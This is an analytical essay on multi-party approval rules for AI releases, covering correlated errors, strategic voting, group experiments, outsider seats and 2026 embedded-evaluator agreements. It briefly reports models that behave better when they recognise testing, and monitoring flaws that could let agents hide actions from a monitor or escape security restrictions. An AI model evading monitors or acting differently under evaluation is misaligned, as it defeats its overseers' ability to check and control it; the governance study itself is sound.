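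At the other extreme is a polyarchy, in which a project goes ahead as soon as any one unit accepts it. A competitive industry resembles this. Suppose five developers can each build the same kind of dangerous system, and each has one decision-maker who would wrongly release it with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one releases it is 67%, the figure in the table for 1-of-5. Requiring several approvals at one developer helps much less if the other four still rely on a single decision-maker.

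These rates apply to a single submission. If a developer submits an unsafe system ten times and the approvers judge it afresh each time, the chance that it passes a 4-of-5 rule at least once is 6.5%, almost ten times the rate for one attempt.

### When approvers make the same mistake

The calculation so far assumes that the approvers err independently, and in practice they often won't. Suppose that 30% of the time all five share a single judgement, and that the rest of the time they judge independently. When they share a judgement they are in effect one approver, who passes an unsafe system with probability 0.2. The rate of false approval under 4-of-5 becomes

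0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.0067 = 0.065, or about 6.5%.

The expected loss rises from 0.14 to 0.73. Of the 6.5 percentage points, 6 come from the shared judgement. Neither appointing fifty approvers nor raising the threshold would remove them, because approvers who always vote together meet either every threshold or none. The 4-of-5 rule is still the best of the three strictest rules, but only because the losses are higher under 3-of-5 (1.04) and 5-of-5 (0.89).

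A company with money to spend on its approval process should make its approvers more independent before adding more of them. If approvers share a judgement 30% of the time, going from 4-of-5 to 5-of-7 reduces the loss from 0.73 to 0.68. Keeping five approvers and halving the rate of shared judgement to 15% reduces the loss from 0.73 to 0.43.

Correlated error also changes how reassuring a unanimous vote is. In this example, about one in 103 systems that get five approvals is unsafe, compared with one in 462 that get four approvals and a refusal. The split vote is more reassuring because the refusal shows that the five approvers didn't all share one judgement. Real approvers can share some assumptions and still disagree, so the effect would be less clear-cut outside the model. Still, a company that gets five quick approvals with no questions should consider whether the reviews were independent.

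In this model, a 30% chance of shared judgement produces a correlation of 0.3 between any two approvers' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier research in which the typical correlation for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, so the model's figure is at the top of that range. The paper's own experiment compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found much higher correlations between each pair's errors, from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data hardly changed the result. Forecast errors aren't the same as wrong votes, so the figure applies only roughly to approvers. But if five approvers had a correlation of 0.77 in the model above, a 4-of-5 rule would pass about 15.5% of unsafe systems, not much better than the 20% for one approver.

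Using more AI models, or better ones, may not make a vote reliable, because models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. A majority of 15 independent voters, each right only 70% of the time, would have been right about 95% of the time. The models did worse because when they got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority didn't always choose it.

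Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined several hundred models and found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they agreed when both were wrong. Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between the models.

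Sienicki and Sienicki warn that checks which share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption can fail together, so their number alone gives little assurance. Human approvers of an AI release can share such weaknesses in several ways. They may all rely on one evaluation report written by the developer, so every review lacks any test the developer forgot to run. If the report is 200 pages long, they may all ask the same AI tool to summarise it and miss a warning that the tool leaves out. They may run separate tests on a model that recognises when it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Or they may all wrongly assume, for example, that the model can't reach the internet from its test environment. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend stronger authorisation, with fewer shared weaknesses, for actions with greater potential consequences.

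Approvers should therefore have different evidence as well as different employers. One could rerun the most important tests, another could read the raw records of what the model did, and a third could look only for reasons to refuse. At the least, each should be able to see the full results instead of a summary.

### Why unanimity can backfire

A unanimous rule has the lowest rate of false approval in the table, but the table assumes that all approvers vote according to their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) explained in *Convicting the Innocent* why approvers might not.

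When a jury can convict only by a unanimous vote, a juror who has doubts may reason that her vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, since otherwise the defendant goes free whatever she does. But if eleven other people have all seen enough to convict, the defendant is probably guilty and her doubts are probably mistaken. So she votes to convict because she wants the correct verdict, not because she is lazy or dishonest.

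The same reasoning applies to the five approvers. Under 5-of-5, an approver with doubts can change the outcome only if the other four approve. If those four voted honestly, only about one in 462 such systems is unsafe. Approving then has an expected loss of about 0.2, compared with about 1 for refusing, so she should approve despite her doubts. But the other four can reason the same way, and if everyone approved regardless of their doubts, the approvals would provide no evidence that the system is safe.

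With the illustrative figures, an approver with doubts still approves about 12% of the time in equilibrium, where no approver can do better by changing only her own behaviour. This raises false approval from 0.03% to 0.23% and lowers false rejection only from 41% to 37%. With ten approvers, those with doubts would approve 47% of the time and false approval would reach 0.40%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same effect for juries that must be unanimous, where the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can rise as the jury gets larger.

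Under a 4-of-5 rule, an approver with doubts is no longer tempted to approve anyway. Her vote changes the outcome only if exactly three of the other four approve. The system then has three favourable judgements and, counting hers, two unfavourable ones. About 7% of such systems are unsafe, which is a high enough risk that she should refuse, as her own evidence already suggests.

Sah and Stiglitz had considered strategic voting ten years earlier and concluded that honest voting was the best strategy under fairly mild conditions. Their proof compared members who follow their evidence with members who vote against it. It didn't consider members who approve regardless of the evidence, which is the strategy that makes unanimity fail.

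*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory on groups of three or six people. Each group faced a decision like a jury's, and its members had private clues about the right answer. The experiment varied whether conviction required a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicted. The theory predicted group decisions less well, because unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule.

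The two results are compatible. In the five-approver example, strategic voting makes unanimity about seven times more likely to pass an unsafe system than honest voting would, but the resulting 0.23% is still lower than the rate for 4-of-5 or 3-of-5. The stronger objection to unanimity is that it blocks many safe systems. With strategic voting, a company also gets less protection in return than it expects.

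Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), added two features of real trials to the theory, the possibility of a mistrial and limited communication between jurors. With either one, honest voting is stable under certain conditions, and unanimity then gives the lowest chance of error. Similarly, a refused AI model can come back after more testing, as a case can after a mistrial, and approvers can talk to one another. But an ordinary jury also has to be unanimous to acquit, whereas under a 5-of-5 rule one refusal is enough to stop a release. Even if everyone votes honestly, 5-of-5 has more than twice the expected loss of 4-of-5 in the example.

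It is also unclear how much a unanimity rule encourages discussion. Feddersen, interviewed in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), thought that unanimity did less to promote discussion than some people had supposed. A practical precaution under any threshold is to have each approver write down what her evidence shows before she votes. An approver who then votes against her own findings has to explain why, and the others can see that she had doubts.

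### Getting enough approvers to answer

An approver can also be ill, on holiday or busy with another model. Since silence doesn't count as approval, absences delay sound releases. The same formula gives the chance that enough approvers are available. If each of the five is independently available 90% of the time, at least three are available 99.1% of the time, at least four 91.9%, and all five only 59%. A 5-of-5 rule would therefore delay a release about two times in five, even if every approver would have said yes.

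Engineers have long used this arithmetic for equipment, such as a set of pumps that keeps a plant running as long as enough of them work. Sah and Stiglitz noted that their committees resemble the networks studied in reliability theory, whose components can fail. An approver who never replies affects the count in the same way as a pump that stops.

Absence adds to the effect of honest mistakes. If each of the five approvers is available with probability 0.9 and, when available, approves a safe system with probability 0.9, each approval arrives on time with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The share of safe systems that fail to get four approvals on time then rises from 8.1% to 24%. Under 5-of-5 it reaches 65%. Some of these failures are only short delays, because an approver who is away on Monday may answer on Thursday, so they should do less harm than a full false rejection. A rule that gives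 approvers two weeks to respond will also lose fewer approvals than one that requires an answer the same evening.

Absences tend to coincide, just as errors do. Several approvers may be away in late December, or an outage may lock all five out of the approval system at once. If only the people present are counted, a 4-of-5 rule becomes 3-of-3 whenever two are missing. That is worse on both counts, since with the illustrative figures 3-of-3 passes 0.8% of unsafe systems and stops 27% of safe ones. A developer that could choose the date could also exclude particular approvers by picking a time when they are away.

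Named deputies are a better solution. If each approver has a deputy who is also independently available 90% of the time, someone can fill each seat 99% of the time, and the company can fill at least four of the five seats 99.9% of the time. The deputies need the same evidence and competence as the approvers they stand in for, and each seat should still have only one vote. The rule also needs a way to replace an approver who leaves permanently. If two of the five organisations close and nobody can appoint successors, the company can never get the four approvals it needs again.

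## Whether several approvers decide better than one

The formula for a *k*-of-*n* rule uses an error rate for each approver and assumes that the rate stays the same when the approver joins a group. In practice, approvers may catch each other's mistakes, but they may also defer to each other or leave the hard work to someone else. Researchers have measured some of these effects in students playing games about coloured balls, interest rates and bribes. The results are fairly encouraging about accuracy and much less so about honesty, but none of the games closely resembles the release of an AI model.

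### Groups make better use of the same evidence

The economist Alan Blinder left his post as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve thinking that committees were slow to act and inclined to compromise. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested this in two experiments, each with 20 groups of five students, mostly Princeton undergraduates. Every student did the task both alone and in the group.

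In the first game, a computer drew balls from an urn that was half blue and half red. At some point in the first ten draws the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the players had to say which. A correct answer earned 60 points, and players lost one point for each draw they took after the change. In the second game, students who had taken a macroeconomics course set interest rates in a simulated economy for 20 quarters. A hidden shock raised or lowered unemployment, and the players had to distinguish it from random noise and move rates in the right direction.

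Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, repeated the interest-rate game for the Bank of England with 34 committees of five students from the London School of Economics. Each member voted at a separate computer, and the median vote became the interest rate.

| Experiment | Measure | Alone | Group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, Princeton | Correct colour | 84.3% | 89.3% |
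| Urn, Princeton | Draws between the change and the answer | 6.40 | 6.60 |
| Interest rates, Princeton | First move in the right direction | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Interest rates, Princeton | Quarters between the shock and the first move | 2.45 | 2.30 |
| Interest rates, Princeton | Average score (maximum 100) | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Interest rates, London | Average score (maximum 100) | 41 | 68 |

The differences in accuracy and score are statistically significant, but the two differences in speed are not. The Princeton groups made about a third fewer mistakes than individuals in the urn game and about 40% fewer first moves in the wrong direction in the interest-rate game. Some of the advantage in the urn game came from practice. When Blinder and Morgan left out the first ten rounds of each kind of play, the advantage shrank from 5 percentage points to 2.9.

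Making a third fewer mistakes is useful, but independent voters could do much better. If five people who were each right 84.3% of the time had drawn from five separate urns and taken a majority vote, they would have been right about 97% of the time. The members of each Princeton group sat around one computer and watched the same balls, so unrepresentative draws misled all of them, and discussion could only help them interpret what they had seen. Five approvers who all read the same evaluation report would probably bring a similarly modest gain.

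Scoring explains much of why the gap looks far larger in London than at Princeton. Missing a target by 0.1 lost one point at Princeton and four in London. The London average for individuals also includes the first rounds, when the students were still learning. When they played alone again in the last four rounds, they averaged 51, so 17 points is a fairer estimate of the committees' advantage than 27.

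Roughly 4 of those 17 points came from taking the median vote, which ignores one or two members who play badly. Lombardelli and colleagues attribute most of the rest to members learning from each other's votes. Both effects would help an approval quorum, but taking the median is more dependable because it works even if the approvers never communicate.

In each committee, the member who did best in the last four rounds scored about as well alone as the committee had. A company that knew which of its people had the best judgement could let that person decide and lose little accuracy. But as Lombardelli and colleagues point out, a company usually can't know this in advance, and in Blinder and Morgan's urn game a best player couldn't be reliably identified even from past scores.

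Blinder and Morgan's *Leadership in Groups* compared groups of four and eight in a later version of the interest-rate game. The larger groups did only very slightly better, and groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one. The experiment used 200 undergraduates, according to Newswise's *Study suggests role of chief economist may be inflated*.

### A group doesn't necessarily wait longer

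Blinder and Morgan were surprised to find that groups were no slower than individuals, but they measured speed by how much evidence people wanted before they acted. They did not time the discussions, though they were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock. Lombardelli and colleagues did not formally test speed. A company therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how many days a quorum would add to a release, especially when the approvers work for different organisations and have other things to do.

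Blinder and Morgan believed that players tended to answer too early, even though a correct answer was worth 60 times as much as saving one draw. In the interest-rate game, players changed rates before the shock had happened in about 15% of cases. If groups ask for no more evidence than individuals do, a quorum without a time-lock won't make a hurried company wait for a test it hasn't run yet.

### What happens to the member who disagrees

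Half of the Princeton groups began under majority rule and half under unanimity, and they later switched. The rule made little difference to their performance. In the urn game, groups were right 89.2% of the time under majority rule and 89.5% under unanimity. In the interest-rate game, they scored 88.0 under majority rule and 88.6 under unanimity. An observer could hardly tell which rule a group was using, because once three or four members agreed, the others almost always went along immediately.

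This did no visible harm in a game where everyone wanted the right answer and saw the same evidence, but it would be a serious problem in an approval quorum. If the last two approvers join as soon as three have agreed, a 4-of-5 rule operates as a 3-of-5 rule. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, that would let through 5.8% of unsafe systems instead of 0.67%. An auditor who counted the signatures would see nothing wrong, because the company would still have four or five on file.

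The Princeton result doesn't remove the earlier objection to unanimity either. The groups had to choose a colour or an interest rate, so a member who held out only prolonged the discussion, whereas a single refusal under a 5-of-5 rule stops a release.

Lombardelli and colleagues tested whether discussion was responsible for the committees' success. Each committee played four rounds in which members could talk and four in which they could see only each other's anonymous votes. The average scores were 67 with discussion and 69 without, too close to count as a difference. Earlier trials with Bank of England staff had given a different result. Lombardelli and colleagues thought discussion would probably help with real monetary policy, which is more complicated.

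Discussion would probably help with an AI release too, because an approver who has found a strange result in a cyberattack test can't convey it with a vote. But during trials for the London experiment, the researchers noticed that when a committee gathered around one computer, the decision leaned towards whoever was typing in the votes, so they sent members back to their own machines. A company can easily take the same precaution by collecting votes separately instead of asking around a table whether anyone objects.

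All these games had correct answers, and players soon learned how well they had done. People who approve AI systems get much poorer feedback. If they refuse a model, they may never learn whether it would have been safe, and a released model may take months to cause harm that anyone can trace to it. This gives them less chance to learn from one another as the London students did. The students also earned more when their group decided better, which isn't always true of people deciding whether their own company should launch a product.

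### When the approvers profit from a bad decision

Anti-corruption guidance often recommends dual control, also called the four-eyes principle, because a briber then has to win over two officials instead of one. Schikora (2011) tested this with 192 participants at the University of Munich in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* and found that adding a second official made corruption more common.

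In the game, a briber offered an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the offer. An official who accepted could then do the favour or keep the bribe without doing it. The favour cost the official 4 units and earned the briber 16, but it cost the public 24, which the experimenter took either from other participants' earnings or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who did the favour could hope for another bribe.

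In some sessions two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they remained divided after that, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could veto the corrupt deal.

With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each official received the full tripled bribe, and 42% when they had to share it. If the two had each been as willing as the single official and had decided independently, the rate would have been below 25%, perhaps as low as 6%.

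Schikora's records of the votes show where the increase came from. The two officials initially disagreed about returning the favour in 32% of deals when each received the full bribe and in 39% when they shared it. The corrupt side eventually won 73% of the first group of disagreements and 53% of the second, despite the other official's veto. If the first disagreement had ended the matter, only about 24% and 22% of deals would have succeeded, roughly the rate for one official. (Some officials might have voted differently at first if they had known that they would get no second vote.)

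The messages help to explain why the honest officials gave in. Officials argued for the strategy that would bring in the most bribes in 56% of the 132 statements, and mentioned the harm to others in only 12%. The pairs also did more to encourage bribers to pay more, by turning down low offers and rewarding high ones. Schikora's estimates suggest that when the offer was only 2 units, pairs completed about 7% to 9% of deals, compared with 15% for a single official. When it was 9 units, they completed 80% to 89%, compared with 64%.

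Working together helped both the interest-rate committees and the bribed officials earn more money in the experiments. The committees earned more by keeping the economy stable, and the officials earned more by harming people outside the group. Schikora therefore recommends group decisions only where the group's own interest matches the aim of the policy.

A release is like a bribe in that insiders at an AI company stand to gain from it, while much of the harm from a bad launch would fall on other people. Schikora's result suggests that adding two more insiders could even make a bad release more likely, by supplying better arguments for it and persuading the one person with doubts.

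### Why some second signatures did reduce bribery

Other experiments have found that the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to agree, can reduce corruption. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied it to the people paying the bribe, so that two of them had to agree before an offer went ahead. This had no effect when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that the principle significantly reduced corruption because it made the outcome of an offer less certain.

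The results may be mixed because Schikora's officials could talk to each other and Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's bribers couldn't. Horten (2018) noticed this pattern in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*. She also cites an experiment in China and Germany by Frank and colleagues, in which groups of three could communicate and the principle again failed to reduce corruption.

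Horten tested the explanation with 177 people at the University of Passau. A bribe succeeded only if both officials accepted it. In one version they decided separately, and in the other they could chat for 30 seconds first.

The chat hardly changed how often individual officials accepted a bribe (50% without it and 52% with it), but it raised the share of bribes that both officials accepted from 25% to 41%. Two independent decisions at 50% would produce exactly 25% (0.5 × 0.5). At 52%, they would produce about 27%, so the other 14 percentage points came from the officials making the same choice more often. The share of bribes that both refused also rose, from 25% to 38%.

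Half a minute of conversation raised the correlation between the two officials' votes from about zero to almost 0.6, so their decisions were much less independent. Horten's experiment was a student project in which participants received snacks instead of cash, and the harm to society was the experimenter tearing up a blank sheet of paper. It is thin evidence for how people act when a career or a large bonus is at stake. Even so, a company that looked only at how often each approver said yes would have missed the change completely.

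Approvers of an AI release may need each other's expertise, so they can't avoid talking altogether. But if each adds a provisional vote to her written findings before they talk, the company can later count, over several releases, how often discussion turned refusals into approvals and approvals into refusals. If nearly all the changes favour release, the discussions may be wearing people down.

Separate votes can also fail when someone passes information to the person seeking approval. In another version of Fan and colleagues' experiment, an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept eliminated the benefit of the four-eyes principle. At an AI company, a release manager who deals with each approver in private could learn the least that each will accept and provide only that. The manager could do this without being dishonest, since getting approvals is the job. Sending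 every approver's questions and conditions to all the others would make this harder.

Nearly all of this research comes from laboratories. *Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption* (Mugellini, 2021), a systematic review, included 29 randomised experiments, 25 in the laboratory and four in the field. Participants in Schikora's experiment earned about €14 on average. Larger sums might tempt more people, but real officials and executives also risk prison or disgrace, so it is hard to say in which direction the laboratory results are wrong.

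### A second check may be only a second look

An honest approver can still add little if she only looks over someone else's work. Hospitals face this problem when two nurses have to check a high-risk medicine. In an independent check, the second nurse calculates the dose from the prescription without seeing the first nurse's answer. In a weaker check, the first nurse shows her the syringe and the calculation and asks whether they look right.

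If a nurse working alone gets 2% of doses wrong, and a second nurse calculates independently with the same error rate, both will be wrong in 0.04% of cases, or one in 2,500. If the second nurse instead sees the first answer and notices only half of the mistakes, 1% of doses will have undetected errors, which is 25 times as many. If the first nurse also works faster because she expects a colleague to catch her mistakes, and her error rate doubles to 4%, the final rate is 2%, the same as for one nurse working alone. These rates are invented, but they show how much the value of a second check depends on whether the checker sees the first answer before calculating.

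An outside organisation that tests an AI model can also read the developer's report before or after doing its own tests. If the developer first sends a report concluding that the model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, the testers may concentrate on whether the report's method looks reasonable. If they receive only the model and the question, they have to devise their own method and may discover something the developer never tried. They can then read the report and investigate any disagreement. Testing first takes more time, so a company may want to reserve it for the tests most likely to decide the release.

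Checking can also make people think less of the person who checks. In experiments by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), each participant had a leader who could choose whether to check the participant's report. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. A second study found that the benefit of checking less came from cheating that leader and subordinate did together, not from cheating at the leader's expense.

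An approver who works alongside a development team may face a mild version of this. If she asks for the raw test records and her colleagues don't, the team may take it as a sign of distrust. Requiring every approver to inspect the records would probably make that reaction less likely, because her request would no longer suggest that she doubts the team.

### Why people try less hard when others are checking

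Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less responsible for an outcome when several people share responsibility for it. The nurse who speeds up because a colleague will check her work is an example. The strategic juror examines the evidence and then overrides her doubts, but someone affected by diffusion of responsibility may never look closely enough to have doubts.

Sharing the decision also gives each approver a practical reason to do less work. A sole approver who misses a danger lets the system through. Under the illustrative 4-of-5 rule, one approver's vote on an unsafe system matters only when exactly three of the other four approve it, so two weeks of careful work would change the outcome for about one unsafe system in 39. The more careful her colleagues are, the less difference her own care makes, and each of them can reason the same way.

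If shared responsibility makes all five approvers a little careless, so that each passes 30% of unsafe systems instead of 20%, the group passes 3.1% instead of 0.67%. If each passes 40%, the group passes 8.7%. The group becomes worse than a single careful approver only when each member passes more than about 51%. These figures assume that the approvers' mistakes are independent. The larger danger is that they all relax for the same reason, such as a well-known testing organisation having already approved the model. Their errors are then correlated, and the group loses its advantage at a much lower individual error rate.

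Software companies often have a version of this rule for ordinary updates. A change advisory board, whose members usually work outside the team that wrote the code, reviews each change before it reaches customers. If the board sees only a one-page description, it can check that the tests passed and that someone has a plan for undoing the change, but it is unlikely to find a subtle error in the code. The engineers may still feel safer because the board approved it. If the board meets only once a week, they may also combine ten small changes into one large one, which makes it harder to find the cause when something breaks.

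It is hard to learn from comparing companies whether such boards reduce failures overall. A company with fragile software or a recent embarrassing outage has more reason to set up a board, so companies with boards could have more failures even if the boards help. A better test would randomly assign similar changes to review by the board or by another engineer on the team, then compare failures and delays. An AI company releases too few major models to run this test on launches, but it could run it on small updates. It could also give approvers old cases with known faults hidden in the evidence and see whether they find more of the faults when they believe they are deciding alone.

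Giving approvers separate tasks makes their errors more independent and keeps responsibility from being spread too thinly. If the cyberattack exercise is later found to have missed something, everyone will know which approver was supposed to rerun it, and she knows this before she signs.

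## Who should approve, and what outsiders need

Three of the five approvers in the launch example work for the company, and two of those three report to the third. Giving each approver a separate task makes them less likely to make the same mistakes, but it doesn't change who can fire whom. A designer therefore has to decide how many seats go to outsiders, and what outsiders need to refuse a release and have that refusal upheld.

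### Counting the seats

Suppose a release needs *k* of *n* approvals, and *m* of the approvers are insiders. If all the insiders approve, the release still needs *k* − *m* approvals from outsiders. Under the 4-of-5 rule with three insiders, one outsider must agree. The outsiders can stop a release by themselves if there are at least *n* − *k* + 1 of them, the blocking minority. Here that is two, so the testing organisation and the government institute can stop the launch if both refuse.

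The outsiders can block a release on their own exactly when the insiders are too few to release a model without them. There are *n* − *m* outsiders and blocking takes at least *n* − *k* + 1 people, so the outsiders can block exactly when *m* is smaller than *k*.

That requirement is weak because the company needs approval from only the more easily persuaded of the two outsiders. Suppose the insiders approve everything, since they all gain from a launch, and each outsider passes 20% of unsafe systems, as in the earlier illustration. An unsafe system then passes unless both outsiders refuse it, so the false approval rate is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. With a single outsider the rate would be only 20%, so adding the second makes approval less reliable by giving the company another person to ask.

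| Rule, if insiders always approve | Insiders | Outsiders | Outside approvals needed | False approval | False rejection | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 36% | 1% | 3.61 |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10.4% | 2.8% | 1.07 |
| 4-of-5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.7% | 5.2% | 0.32 |
| 5-of-5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4% | 19% | 0.57 |
| 6-of-7 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.7% | 5.2% | 0.32 |

The losses use the same costs as before. The third and last rows match because both rules require three of four outsiders to approve. An insider who always says yes only adds one to both the number of approvers and the number of approvals.

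A company that doesn't want to add seats can count the two groups separately, for example by requiring four approvals, of which two must come from outsiders. With three insiders and two outsiders, this gives each outsider a veto. Compared with the plain 4-of-5 rule, the separate count raises the expected loss from 0.14 to 0.23 if the insiders judge honestly, but reduces it from 3.61 to 0.57 if they approve everything. It is therefore worth having if there is more than about a 3% chance that the insiders will approve everything. However, each release then has to wait for two particular organisations, each of which needs a deputy.

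Insiders should still have seats, because they know things that outsiders don't. In the example, the person who withdrew was an insider, the head of safety. But insiders don't need enough seats to block a release, since a company that doesn't want to release a model can just not ask for approval. Giving outsiders the majority therefore takes less control from the company than it appears to.

Some blockchain networks already reserve seats for outsiders on their security councils, the groups of key-holders who can change a network's code in an emergency. L2BEAT, a site that rates networks built on top of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects a minimum share of a council's members to come from outside the organisation that runs the network. Whether a given share lets outsiders block a decision depends on how many approvals the council requires. If an eight-member council requires six,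 blocking takes three outsiders, because with only two (25%) the six insiders can approve a decision by themselves. A rule for AI releases should therefore set the number of outsiders from the council's size and approval threshold, and recalculate it whenever either changes.

### From advice to a vote

The weakest power a board can have is to advise. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that could only make recommendations. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a limited trial of Taser-armed drones. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the drones anyway. Within days nine board members had resigned and Axon had paused the project.

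The board had some power, since the public row seems to have helped stop the drones. But its members could use that power only once, because they had to leave to use it. An approver with a vote can refuse one model and stay to review the next.

An outsider's power to publish lasts longer, but its value depends on timing. In September 2026 OpenAI listed seven principles for outside assessors, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle would give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but if the model launches in the meantime, customers may be using it before they learn what the assessors found.

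A power to delay a release gives time for a rerun or a second opinion, after which the company can go ahead. A veto blocks the release until its holder withdraws it, but some vetoes must be used by a deadline. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, recounts that the 1938 US drug law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and that amendments in 1962 extended this to 180. An overworked official who misses such a deadline loses the chance to refuse. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a release that needed her approval would still be waiting. For an understaffed office, a vote is therefore safer than a veto with a deadline.

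A regulator's refusal can still matter a great deal. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, rejected the application to sell thalidomide in the United States, and the drug was later found to cause birth defects. The applicant couldn't dismiss her because she didn't work for it.

*Certified Safe* would give an AI regulator similar authority at two steps. A developer would need the regulator's permission before training a model above a large threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator would list requirements for deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. Deployment would need approval from both the regulator and the developer, which is a 2-of-2 rule with one outsider. Settling the requirements before anyone has seen the results is a good idea for any approver, because it prevents the approver from weakening them to fit the results.

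ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, gives outsiders something close to a vote on using the master key that protects the top level of the DNS against forged records. It uses the key at ceremonies held several times a year. Volunteers from the internet community, who don't work for ICANN, hold physical keys to the boxes containing the smartcards that activate the equipment. The staff can't carry out a ceremony unless at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to the site take part.

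The volunteers mostly check that ICANN's staff follow a written script, which anyone can compare with what happens in the room. ICANN's example shows that a large organisation can depend on unpaid outsiders for a critical operation. But an AI release has no comparable script, so the example is little evidence of how well outsiders would judge an ambiguous test result.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has only indirect power over releases. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. Directors can replace a chief executive, so this power is real but slow. A trustee who learns on Thursday of a dangerous launch planned for Monday cannot vote on it and would have to persuade the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees'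 consent. The design is probably more useful for appointing external approvers than for approving releases, since the trust already chooses directors.

### Embedded evaluators in 2026

Outside testing used to cover only the models themselves. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside groups have tested early checkpoints of its models before release since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, their tests covered areas including offensive cybersecurity, scheming, and the ability to plan laboratory work. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can also examine how the company trains, monitors and uses its models.

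In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of such evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The Indian Express reported that at Anthropic they would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of the internal risk assessment teams. They would check whether the company keeps to its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

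OpenAI had already hosted a small trial. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Another potentially let OpenAI's coding agents escape their security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions.

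Two people found all this in three weeks, which is a good argument for deep access. But the terms limited what the public could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An approver with a vote could have withheld approval until someone verified them.

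On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The agreements differ a good deal in their main terms, many of which thezvi quotes at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some staff | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
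| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour, monitoring records | One training run at first |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some staff | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

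Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks on site and hopes for about eight more in early 2027, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and has a preliminary agreement for a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

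OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because it makes the company look bad. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the summer trial.

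Apollo's terms for conversations are stricter. It can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If the logs are outside Apollo's agreed scope and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

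### Short of what an employee can see

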